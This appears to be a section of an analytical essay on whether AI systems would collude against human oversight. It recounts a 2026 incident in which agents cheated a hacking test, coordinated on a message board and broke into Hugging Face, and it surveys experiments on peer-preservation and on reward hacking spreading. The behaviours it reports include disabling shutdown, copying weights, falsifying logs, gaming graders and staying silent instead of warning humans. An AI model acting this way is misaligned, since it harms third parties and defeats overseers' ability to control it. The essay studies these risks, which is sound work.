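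AIs may be able to check one another's promises, but a method good enough for that might also help humans, who could have several AIs examine the same network and compare the results. Humans would gain little if only a superintelligence could understand the evidence, or if all the examining AIs were colluding. Christiano's point about early systems is relevant because AIs that use the same tools as human researchers have no private way of verifying promises.

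Collusion is much easier between copies of one model. An AI can check whether two files are identical without understanding either of them. If it already knows it is dealing with a copy of itself, it doesn't even need to read the file, because it can expect the copy to think as it does. Suppose it believes that the copy will make the same choice with probability *s*. With the payoffs above, its expected payoff is 3*s* if it keeps quiet and *s* + 5(1 − *s*) if it reports. Keeping quiet looks better if *s* is more than 5/7, or about 71%.

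Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to keep quiet, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Christiano suggests that developers could discourage such reasoning through their influence over how AIs make decisions. But nobody knows how to do this reliably, and it would be simpler not to have copies of a model check each other.

Two different AIs might not need to read each other if they built an enforcer, like Consensus-1, that is easier to check than either of them. But they would have to put it in charge of something, and humans might notice. AIs that want similar things may not need proof that the others will cooperate. OpenAI's agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 after exchanging messages.

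### Borrowing from human institutions

Human institutions have long dealt with collusion, and Drexler's 2025 restatement takes organisations as its model. His division of AI work into proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing is a version of *separation of duties*, the rule that the clerk who approves a payment shouldn't be the one who makes it. Fraud then requires at least two people or, in Drexler's case, two AI systems. This is a real gain if the systems are different, but if the same model fills both roles, the duties aren't really separated.

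Competition authorities use leniency. The first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape punishment, which gives every member a reason to confess before somebody else does. Something similar might work on AIs that are considering a joint takeover. Suppose success would be worth 100 to each of them, reporting the plot earns a reward worth 10, and an AI that keeps quiet gets nothing if another reports. The value of keeping quiet depends on how many others there are and how far each can be relied on:

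| Chance that each other AI keeps quiet | Value of silence with one other AI | Value of silence with 19 others |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 38 |
| 90% | 90 | 14 |
| 85% | 85 | 5 |

With one partner, the AI keeps quiet in every row. With 19, it reports the plot once its confidence in each of the others falls to 85%, though the reward is a tenth of what it would get from success. So leniency helps most when there are many AIs and they have reason to doubt one another. The calculation treats their decisions as independent. If the 19 others are copies of the AI, or if it can read their programs, its confidence may be close to 100%, and the reward would have to be worth almost as much as success to make it report the plot.

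Like the reward for Salamon's boxed AI, leniency works only if the AI wants what humans offer and expects to receive it. Humans would also have to check informers' reports, since an AI rewarded for each report has a reason to accuse innocent AIs. Researchers have begun laboratory tests of how models behave when they have to judge or shut down other models.

Christiano considers going further by making the AIs' interests directly opposed, so that a critic gains exactly the points that a proposer loses. No deal within such a game can benefit both. But humans award the points, and two AIs could still both gain by taking control of the scoring, or of the world outside the game if they care about that.

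Humans can catch a critic that keeps quiet about flaws by planting flaws in some of the designs and checking whether the critic reports them. If one flaw in 20 is a plant, a critic that ignores every flaw has a 36% chance of getting through the first 20 flaws without being caught, and about a 1% chance of getting through 90. Such audits work well against a critic that habitually keeps quiet, but poorly against one that waits for a single catastrophic flaw and ignores only that, because the flaw it ignores has just a 5% chance of being a plant. Humans could raise this chance to 95% by planting 19 of every 20 flaws, which might be feasible because truly dangerous flaws should be rare.

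All these figures assume that the critic can't tell a planted test case from a real one. Humans would have trouble fooling a superintelligence, so Christiano suggests using other AIs to produce convincing test cases. Those AIs might be colluding too, so it would make sense to get the tests from a different developer's model, or from an older one too weak to be dangerous. A weak model may not write convincing enough tests. A rival company's model probably could, but the company being audited might be reluctant to show its rival so much of its work.

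Rotation is another common measure. American law requires accounting firms to change the partner in charge of a public company's audit every five years, so that auditor and client don't get too comfortable together. Humans can rotate AI systems far more thoroughly, by starting every task with a fresh copy that remembers nothing. They can also run the same critic many times from the same starting point and compare its answers under different conditions, which is impossible with a human auditor, who would remember the earlier attempts. But a fresh copy has the same goals as the old one. If the critic keeps quiet because of those goals, and not because of a relationship it has built up, rotation doesn't help unless a different model takes over. Wiping memory also makes agents much less useful on long projects, so companies will be under pressure not to do it.

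Real differences between models could be the hardest requirement to meet. Developers copy one another's methods and train on much of the same text, so models from different companies may miss the same flaws, or withhold reports in the same situations, without coordinating.

Preventing collusion among one group of AIs does not restrain AIs outside it. In an exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky granted that some fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate with each other, and asked how humans would use them to stop a stronger system from destroying the world six months later. Drexler replied that humans should use them to design, test and build defences in advance. He argued that defenders would move first and have far more physical resources, so stronger systems could "plan whatever they want, but with limited effect". This may work against some threats, such as cyberattacks, because AIs could find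 and repair weaknesses before an attack. Building factories and stockpiles takes longer, and six months is not much time for it.

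## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

Drexler wants AI systems to check one another. More than a thousand AI agents had the chance to do so in July 2026, when they found a way to exchange messages during an OpenAI security test in which they were supposed to work alone. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The fullest public account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining its records of the incident.

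### From a security test to a break-in

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the data any other way. But ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises are impossible, because the weakness doesn't give access to the data.

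OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store and could see traces of one another's activity there. Late on 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a message in the store asking for ideas. Others were already searching the store for ways to cheat. Within three hours, 53 agents were using it as a message board and had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that most of the agents in the test never found the board.

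Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right answer to any exercise without doing it. They could have passed by submitting those answers, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how they had got them. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated grader would check this. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and some tried to falsify the records of their own actions.

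The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the grader. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own code there. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack.

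Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all of the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control ended their runs, but don't know what. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Agents had been messaging each other before this test, and continued afterwards. In an essay drawing on OpenAI's own report, Patel writes that agents in training began using the same store to communicate in May. OpenAI erased their messages in early July while fixing a security flaw, but the staff responsible for detecting incidents didn't realise the agents had been talking to each other. After 13 July, agents running a newer model found the board the Hugging Face attackers had left behind. By 19 July they had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI noticed and quickly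 shut them down. One of its researchers later said this cluster had no access to the files containing OpenAI's models. No independent investigator had examined this second break-in when Patel wrote about it.

The later agents were fresh copies with no memory of earlier tasks, which should make collusion harder, but they could read their predecessors' notes and build on their work.

### How the agents organised themselves

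About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same impossible task found the board. It had a much larger budget, which limits how much work an agent can do before it has to finish. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the second agent became the main coordinator of the cheating projects. It divided the work, put particular agents in charge of each part and had some of them recruit others. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work traceable to it.

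The agents also developed rules for managing shared files and tools. A file or tool could have an owner, and other agents could call for a hold or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. Another agent had a spare copy but hesitated to use it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It announced a countdown and replaced the file when no veto came, and the owner later thanked it. But the rules sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none replied in time.

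On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages to prove who wrote them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

A signature shows who sent a message, but not whether the sender will keep a promise. Each program in Tennenholtz's proof cooperates only after checking that the other will too. OpenAI's agents mostly shared what they knew without asking for anything in return. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades of favours and noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

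Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Several projects needed experiments that could crash an agent or make its task impossible to finish, so recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left. One volunteer promised to take part, then asked for two more hours to work on its own task. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. The volunteer seems to have given in, after reasoning that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead.

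These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Many of the volunteers had already seen the answer to their exercise, so they believed the grader would fail them whatever they did next. One that still had a very large budget agreed to an experiment after deciding that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Agents with more to lose could be less willing to volunteer. The agent that first proposed one series of experiments cancelled its own contribution minutes before submitting its answer, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn.

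### Whether any agent objected

Agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules, and some asked themselves whether the attack was ethical. This seldom made much difference. One agent wrote in its reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues do describe three exceptions:

- One agent concluded that another's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and decided not to take part.
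- One decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but went on using stolen login details.
- One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

The agent that vetoed the polite email did not object to the break-in, and it had the same name on the board as the agent that found the way into Hugging Face's servers. The veto worked, so the agents had a way to restrain one another, but Wijk and colleagues report no attempt to veto the attack as a whole.

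It is unclear how many agents refused to join the attack. Fewer than 54 of the 533 already on the board stayed out, and some of those may have been working on something else. About 500 of the 1,200 agents that ever used the board didn't take part, but some had stopped running before the attack began. The investigators based some of their findings about ethical doubts on samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they could have missed other refusals.

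To search more thoroughly for attempts to warn humans, they had an AI model look through all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to report the cheating or the attack, or considered doing so. It found ten possible cases, of which between three and six were real. Cotra's figure of "half a dozen" in her interview with Patel is therefore the top of the range. In every case the agent considered a warning but didn't try to send one.

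Some of these agents thought that reporting the problem wasn't part of their task. Others saw no way to do it, and one wrote, "We can notify? No user." But the agents had gained internet access by then, and Cotra points out that they could have emailed someone. A few took their concerns to the message board instead. One called for urgent containment after it saw a private key in the logs, but it asked other agents for help rather than humans.

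With so many agents, even a small tendency to report should have produced a warning. If each of the 1,200 had decided independently, the chance of complete silence would have been as follows:

| Chance that each agent warns a human | Chance that none of 1,200 does |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 6 in a million |
| 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 30% |
| 0.01% | 89% |

So either each agent had well under a 1% chance of speaking up, or their decisions weren't independent. Both are probably true. If all 1,200 agents were disposed to behave the same way, they provided hardly more protection than one would have.

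### Why they kept quiet

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Nearly all the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. This is nearly the opposite of the diversity Drexler recommends. Patel says the agents were "like one guy, really", and thinks an independently trained model might have been more likely to report the others. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents didn't report anything either, but they are a poor test of this idea because OpenAI trained both models.

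The agents also had no reason to compete. OpenAI scored each one separately, so one agent's success didn't lower the others' scores, and a way of cheating that worked for one would help many. Nobody had asked them to watch each other or offered them anything for reporting misconduct. The incident shows that agents with the same goal don't act as Drexler's critics on their own. It is much weaker evidence that a critic trained for that role would fail.

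According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own AI-assisted detection first revealed the intrusion. People were slow to respond. Hugging Face's chief executive told Patel that the team hadn't considered the issue very critical at first. The main break-in happened on a Saturday, and the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

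Training may explain some of the cooperation. OpenAI had taught its agents to work together using an approved tool, and agents may also have scored better in training when they used the software store as a message board. If so, they had already learned the benefits of cooperation before July. Cotra thinks training can't explain everything, because no training run had rewarded anything like the whole plan, which lasted for days and included an attack on another company.

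The impossible exercises were probably at least as important. The reasoning behind the takeover condition also applies to cheating. An agent whose exercise can't be solved gets nothing if it follows the rules or if its cheating fails, so any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile, unless the agent cares about the rules themselves. OpenAI could have changed this incentive by giving agents credit for reporting that an exercise was broken.

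Cotra mentions another OpenAI case that supports this explanation. In a biology exercise, an agent lacked a tool it needed, and it too broke out of its containment and cheated. But a few agents on the board had solvable exercises, and one of them helped with the cheating even though it could have passed honestly. It used its correct answer to confirm that the shared method worked.

### Halfway to a takeover, or a badly designed test

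In a blog post after the investigation, Cotra judged that agents had come "more than 50% of the way" to taking over (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 471*). This is her estimate of how far the incident went towards a takeover, starting from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. It is not the probability that a takeover will happen.

Cotra gives several reasons for this in her interview with Patel. A year earlier, a typical case of cheating was one agent tampering with a test over a few minutes, while these agents worked together on projects for days. They tried to get internet access and login details because these might be generally useful, much as Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted. They were also willing to take risks for one another.

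The takeover Cotra fears would begin inside an AI company. Agents would secretly start more copies of themselves on the company's computers, then recruit each new model and interfere with the systems meant to detect them. Meanwhile the company, and later governments, would hand over more of their work to AI. In August 2026 she expected agents to be capable of the first step within six months unless security improved dramatically.

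The agents in July did little to hide from humans. They often tried to get around automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they were thinking about human observers. In the clearest cases, agents gave harmful code an innocent-sounding description before submitting it to Hugging Face. Those that broke into OpenAI's own systems were conspicuous enough that its security team noticed.

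This is reassuring about these particular agents, but Cotra suspects it would take little to change their behaviour. They tried to fool an automated grader because they had read about one. She thinks that if the paper had said people read the transcripts, the agents would probably have tried just as hard to fool people.

Others put more of the blame on the people who ran the test. Platformer, a technology newsletter, quotes a critic who says that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action". There is a lot of evidence that OpenAI designed the test badly. It gave agents exercises that they couldn't solve, let them share a software store that didn't keep users apart, and left them running for days. It had also switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking to measure how well the model could hack. Wijk and colleagues think these filters would probably have blocked many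 of the model's actions in the attack. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate, and the company has tightened its containment of new models.

But the prompt can't be the only source of the agents' intentions, because its instructions were to use one specific weakness and the agents did something else. Platformer's columnist replies that OpenAI is responsible for what its models do and also doesn't fully control them, and both can be true. Bad design explains how the agents met and why so many wanted to cheat. It explains less well why agents that knew they were breaking into another company's servers carried on, although they might have warned OpenAI if it had given them an easy way to do so.

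Some readers accused Patel of making the agents sound too human. He answers that no one can make sense of their behaviour without ideas such as motivation and collaboration. The agents' talk of "sacrifice" is weak evidence of loyalty, since models learn such words from human writing. Their actions are stronger evidence, because agents stopped working on their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to get information that only the others could use.

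Cotra's "more than 50%" is hard to assess because nobody knows how difficult the remaining steps are. Staying hidden for months may be much harder than attacking a company over a weekend. The agents also weren't very effective. They never found a general way past the grader they imagined, and they could have passed on the first night by submitting the answers they already had. Wijk and colleagues can't say how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. Still, the agents got into a company's servers without permission, and more capable ones might waste less effort.

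### What the investigators could have missed

Wijk and colleagues focused almost entirely on the events of 7–13 July. Their investigation didn't cover the messages exchanged during training in May or the later break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so they couldn't test whether it would have behaved differently with solvable exercises or a way to report problems. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but the researchers say the removals weren't important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

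The investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts contained only roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They and OpenAI discovered this by trying to trace a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI then gave the investigators a much larger set, and when they repeated the check with 100 random messages, they could identify the likely author of 99. They estimate that they still lacked a little under 10% of the agents' activity on the board, and some agents had also communicated elsewhere. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified commands, apparently small tests, and the investigators can't rule out subtler changes they missed.

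The investigators' greatest difficulty was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and it produced over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked what they could, but some errors went unnoticed for some time before they found them. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. According to Platformer, the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them and weren't confident they would have noticed.

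This matters for the finding that no agent warned a human, because GPT-5.6 Sol did that search too. It missed evidence in another search, so it could also have overlooked an agent that considered a warning. Deliberate deception seems less likely, because a model trying to protect the agents would have little reason to hide their attempts to do the right thing. A warning that reached someone at OpenAI or Hugging Face would probably also have come to light in some other way.

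The investigators saw a more specific problem in how GPT-5.6 Sol described misconduct. An agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. The copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that summarised this transcript didn't make clear that the label was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no evidence that either copy was misleading them on purpose.

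## Experiments in which AI systems judge or shut down other AI systems

Nobody had asked the agents in the Hugging Face attack to check one another. Two studies from 2026 come closer to the arrangement Drexler has in mind. In the first, researchers gave a model a job that would end in the shutdown of another AI system and checked whether it did the job honestly. In the second, coding agents saw a teammate cheat on a task and could either copy the cheat or report that the task was broken.

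### Grading an AI that faces shutdown

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. Each worked as an agent for a fictional company. If it did its task honestly, the company would shut down a second agent, its peer. Nobody told the model to protect the peer, and *peer-preservation* is the researchers' name for what happens when it does so anyway. They used six scenarios:

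| Task | Result of honest work | What counts as protecting the peer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the peer's finances, or mark its answers (two scenarios) | The peer fails and the company shuts it down | Giving it a passing grade |
| Mark its answers, with access to the shutdown settings | The same | Switching the shutdown off |
| Mark its answers and carry out the shutdown, with or without human monitoring | The same | Sparing it more often when nobody is watching |
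| Clear out a server that holds the peer's weights (two scenarios) | The weights disappear | Copying them to another server |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model again.

In the main version, the model learned about its peer from a memory file. The file described 47 rounds of economic games in which players gain by trusting each other. It gave the peer a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 if it had cooperated, 5.2 if its record was mixed and 2.1 if it had been uncooperative. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, explains that the researchers chose games because the games were unrelated to the task. The peer was normally another copy of the same model, so "Gemini Agent 1" would judge "Gemini Agent 2".

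A model that grades badly could look like one that is protecting its peer, so the researchers repeated the grading tasks without any shutdown policy and subtracted the rate of inflated grades in those runs. They counted every case of changed settings or copied weights, without a similar subtraction.

All eight models protected their peers to some degree, even peers they recognised as uncooperative, though they protected cooperative ones more. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) gives some rates from an earlier version of the study with seven models. In the most extreme results, Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal still leaves the task undone,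 but humans know about it and can give the job to something else.

Models also protected themselves more when they knew they had a peer. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1% of trials without a peer and 31% with one. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports larger increases in a separate experiment, from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Adding a second AI as a check could therefore make the first one harder to switch off, although at least one of the four models Yang tested complied fully.

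### Loyalty, mercy or play-acting

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, covered five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different numbers when they ran Gemini 3 Flash again, possibly because Google had changed the model. The original 99.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to what Gemini 3 Flash would do today.

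The scenarios are also artificial. The fictional company is called OpenBrain, like the one in *AI 2027*, and a model trained on *AI 2027* could take the name as a cue for a story in which AIs conspire. Potter and colleagues list role-play as a possible explanation. They also tried the server scenarios in software that companies actually use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied its peer's weights. In 16 of these runs, an agent inspected the weights file and found that it was almost entirely zeros, but the researchers noticed no major change in behaviour. This is only weak evidence against role-play, since a role-playing model has no reason to stop when it finds that the file is fake. But an agent that is role-playing a disloyal employee can still do real damage if it has access to a company's servers.

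Some instructions allowed an innocent explanation for the model's behavior. In one server scenario, the company asked the model to clear a disk and didn't forbid keeping copies, so saving a huge file first might have been ordinary caution. The difference in how the model treated trusted and untrusted peers partly answers this objection, because the file was the same and only the history with the peer changed. The model was also told in the prompt that it couldn't ask for clarification. A human employee with doubts would probably ask the boss, but the model could only obey, refuse or act on its own.

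Another worry is that the wording of a prompt can produce this sort of behaviour. Kahn describes work by Google DeepMind on earlier experiments in which models resisted their own shutdown. The models almost never did so unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

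The researchers suggested that the results reflected either a general reluctance to harm other agents or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity", as quoted by Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*. The replication tested these explanations by replacing the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire after a low score. Four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. In the follow-up, a model had room for only one of its peer's weights or a human partner's files, and in some runs it moved company files out of the way to save both. These results look more like a general reluctance to harm than AI solidarity, although in one run Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete the company's archive of customer transactions.

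The motive for leniency matters for takeover, though not for a company that only wants accurate grades. An AI that dislikes harm to anyone might help humans against a dangerous AI, while one that is loyal to other AIs would not. The experiments don't show which motive is more likely. The peers in them lost money or gave poor answers, and none was trying to seize power. A judge that is lenient towards a weak peer might still report a dangerous one, or it might also be reluctant to shut that one down.

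### How cheating spreads through a team

An AI that sees misconduct may copy it instead of reporting it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this through 17 experiments, preregistering the design and predictions of each. The 20,111 agents ran on six commercial models, but about four in five used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Unlike the agents in July, these had an approved way to report an impossible exercise, and only 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when working alone.

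Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed each teammate's code and whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap may come from the problems themselves. These agents saw whatever their teammates had really submitted, and a problem that tempted one agent would probably tempt the next. A later experiment avoided this by controlling what was in the record:

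| Model | Cheated with no cheat in the record | With one accepted cheat | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's 44% cheating rate is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because one sentence in the team instructions stated that the system accepted any work that passed the visible tests. With no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated if they had read this sentence, and 4 of 68 if they hadn't. So a fair estimate of the effect of one accepted cheat on this model is the rise from 44% to 96%, not from 7% to 94%.

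Cheating also spread where nobody had approved it. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 others never did. Among the rest, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the first problem, the overall share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. But nobody cheated on the second problem, which made up a third of all submissions, so the spread seems to depend heavily on the task.

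The cheating carried over to new tasks, though mostly within one conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a fresh problem 70% of the time, versus 32% for agents that hadn't. When a new copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This somewhat supports Drexler's advice to use models that don't remember earlier tasks.

### What rejecting a cheat changed

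Vaid tested whether catching a cheat and marking it as rejected stops other agents from copying it. Agents saw the same cheat by a teammate with different labels. Nearly all of them copied it when the record said "accepted", and a smaller majority did when it said "rejected". In another version, the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. This cut copying from 96% to 68%.

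Vaid gives two reasons why agents might copy an accepted cheat: the label suggests that cheating is allowed, and the code shows how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission but leaves the code visible. Both reasons seem to matter. Removing the sentence about how the system accepts work reduced the number of agents that copied the cheat from 81 to 68 out of 84, so official approval had some effect. But most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, which suggests that seeing a working method was often enough. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

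Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came in time. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied it if the record had already accepted the cheat. In another experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid arranged these warnings, so the results show that speaking up helps, but not that an agent would do it unprompted. The location of the warning also mattered, as a note that an honest agent left above its own code in the record had almost no effect.

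### When AI systems judge honestly

The best evidence in favour of AI judges comes from the same study. In one experiment, Vaid had a GPT-5.6 Luna agent review each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Luna nearly always cheats after seeing a teammate do it successfully, so the same model can evidently cheat in one role and review strictly in another. This supports Drexler's idea of giving some systems the specific job of finding faults. However, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway, so the review did not stop cheats from influencing other agents.

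The choice of model also matters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's models were consistently more honest across studies, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cheated less than two of Anthropic's models in a similar experiment. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open-weight models to cheat on coding tests and showed their work to 14 other models. After ten examples of one kind of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 used it 85% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77%, Claude Opus 5 17% and GPT-5.5 less than 1%. When GPT-5.5 failed at first and could try again, it cheated in about a quarter of those cases.

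The two studies used different models, cheats and instructions, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that a good result in one setting is weak evidence of what will happen in another. Using models from different developers doesn't necessarily stop misconduct from spreading, because in Hu and colleagues' experiments a frontier model often learned the cheat from a much weaker model built by another company. Some models may have avoided copying the cheat only because they couldn't make it work.

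Hu and colleagues also tried separate AI verifiers, which blocked most of the cheats. Most verifiers let more cheats through when told a submission had passed the automatic tests. This fits Vaid's finding about accepted work and suggests that a judge should reach its verdict before it receives any others. The strictest verifiers also rejected some honest solutions, a problem that Drexler's scheme would face with many critics.

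A judge from a different developer has a clearer advantage over a model reviewing what it has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate computer code and other actions for correctness or risk. In a fresh conversation, GPT-5 rated a randomly chosen working program above a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it rated code in the same response in which it had written it. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code containing a security flaw that a hidden instruction had led it to write.

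The bias mostly disappeared when models rated the work of other models or of humans. Moving the code to a new conversation also largely solved the problem, so the remedy doesn't require a second developer. Telling the model in the new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. Khullar and colleagues think it unlikely that these models were scheming, and conclude that failures resembling collusion can arise without any intent to collude. The leniency in the peer-preservation scenarios could have an equally ordinary cause.

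Judges also favour their own style of work in fresh conversations. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each judge put its own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT models gave higher scores to other models from the same family, while Llama and Mistral models didn't. Research surveyed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) links this preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, so a model may give answers higher scores simply because they resemble what it would have written.

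Comparisons between models can still be useful despite these biases. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond to risks to children, used several leading models to grade answers, including their own. The models' relative results were similar whichever judge graded them. A small bias matters most near a threshold, where one or two points decide whether a system stays in use. Using judges from several companies could reduce the bias, since they are less likely to favour the same models.

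### Stronger judges and higher stakes

It is unclear whether more capable models are better judges. In the replication of the peer-preservation study, larger models in the Qwen3.5 family generally protected their peers less than smaller ones did, though the decline wasn't steady. Safety training could work better on larger models, or larger models could be better at recognising a test. If they are recognising the test, the lower rates may not carry over to real use, least of all in a misaligned superintelligence.

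Letting models reason for longer did not reliably reduce peer-preservation, which fell in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 but rose in Gemini 3 Flash. Simple confusion is an unlikely explanation for Kimi K2.5's behaviour. In 99% of the cases where it protected its peer, its reasoning included a statement that this conflicted with its instructions and a justification for doing it.

Even a perfect score in a limited number of trials can't rule out occasional failures. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test 84 times out of 84, but a model that failed 3.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting the same score. That failure rate may be acceptable for ordinary software, but not when a single missed report could let a takeover succeed. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in real use as in the test.

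The tasks were also much easier to judge than a superintelligence's plans would be. Vaid's reviewer could read a short program and see that it had been written to fit a test, but judging a superintelligence's plan might require predicting whether a new microbe would become dangerous in ten years. A more capable system can still fool an honest AI judge, and these experiments involved little deliberate effort to do so.

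These experiments also involved little bargaining. A model that spared its peer got nothing in return, and a cheating agent couldn't promise its reviewer a share of its future gains. The theory of collusion is mostly about AIs that have goals and can make deals with each other. Today's models sometimes protect or imitate one another without a deal, which is evidence against rivalry arising by itself. But they might not do so if reporting the other AI helped them achieve their goals. In the monitored version of the peer-preservation test, the company threatened to retrain or replace a dishonest judge but never offered to reward an honest one.

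## Promising an AI a reward or legal rights for cooperating

Humans could try to make cooperation more attractive by promising an AI something it wants before it is strong enough to take it by force.

Shulman suggested that developers who can't make AI systems reliably safe might still reduce the danger by building systems whose wants take few resources to satisfy and credibly committing to satisfy them. Such an offer could be enough to dissuade an AI that isn't confident of winning from attacking, since it already has less reason to attack than an all-powerful one.

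### How much an AI would want

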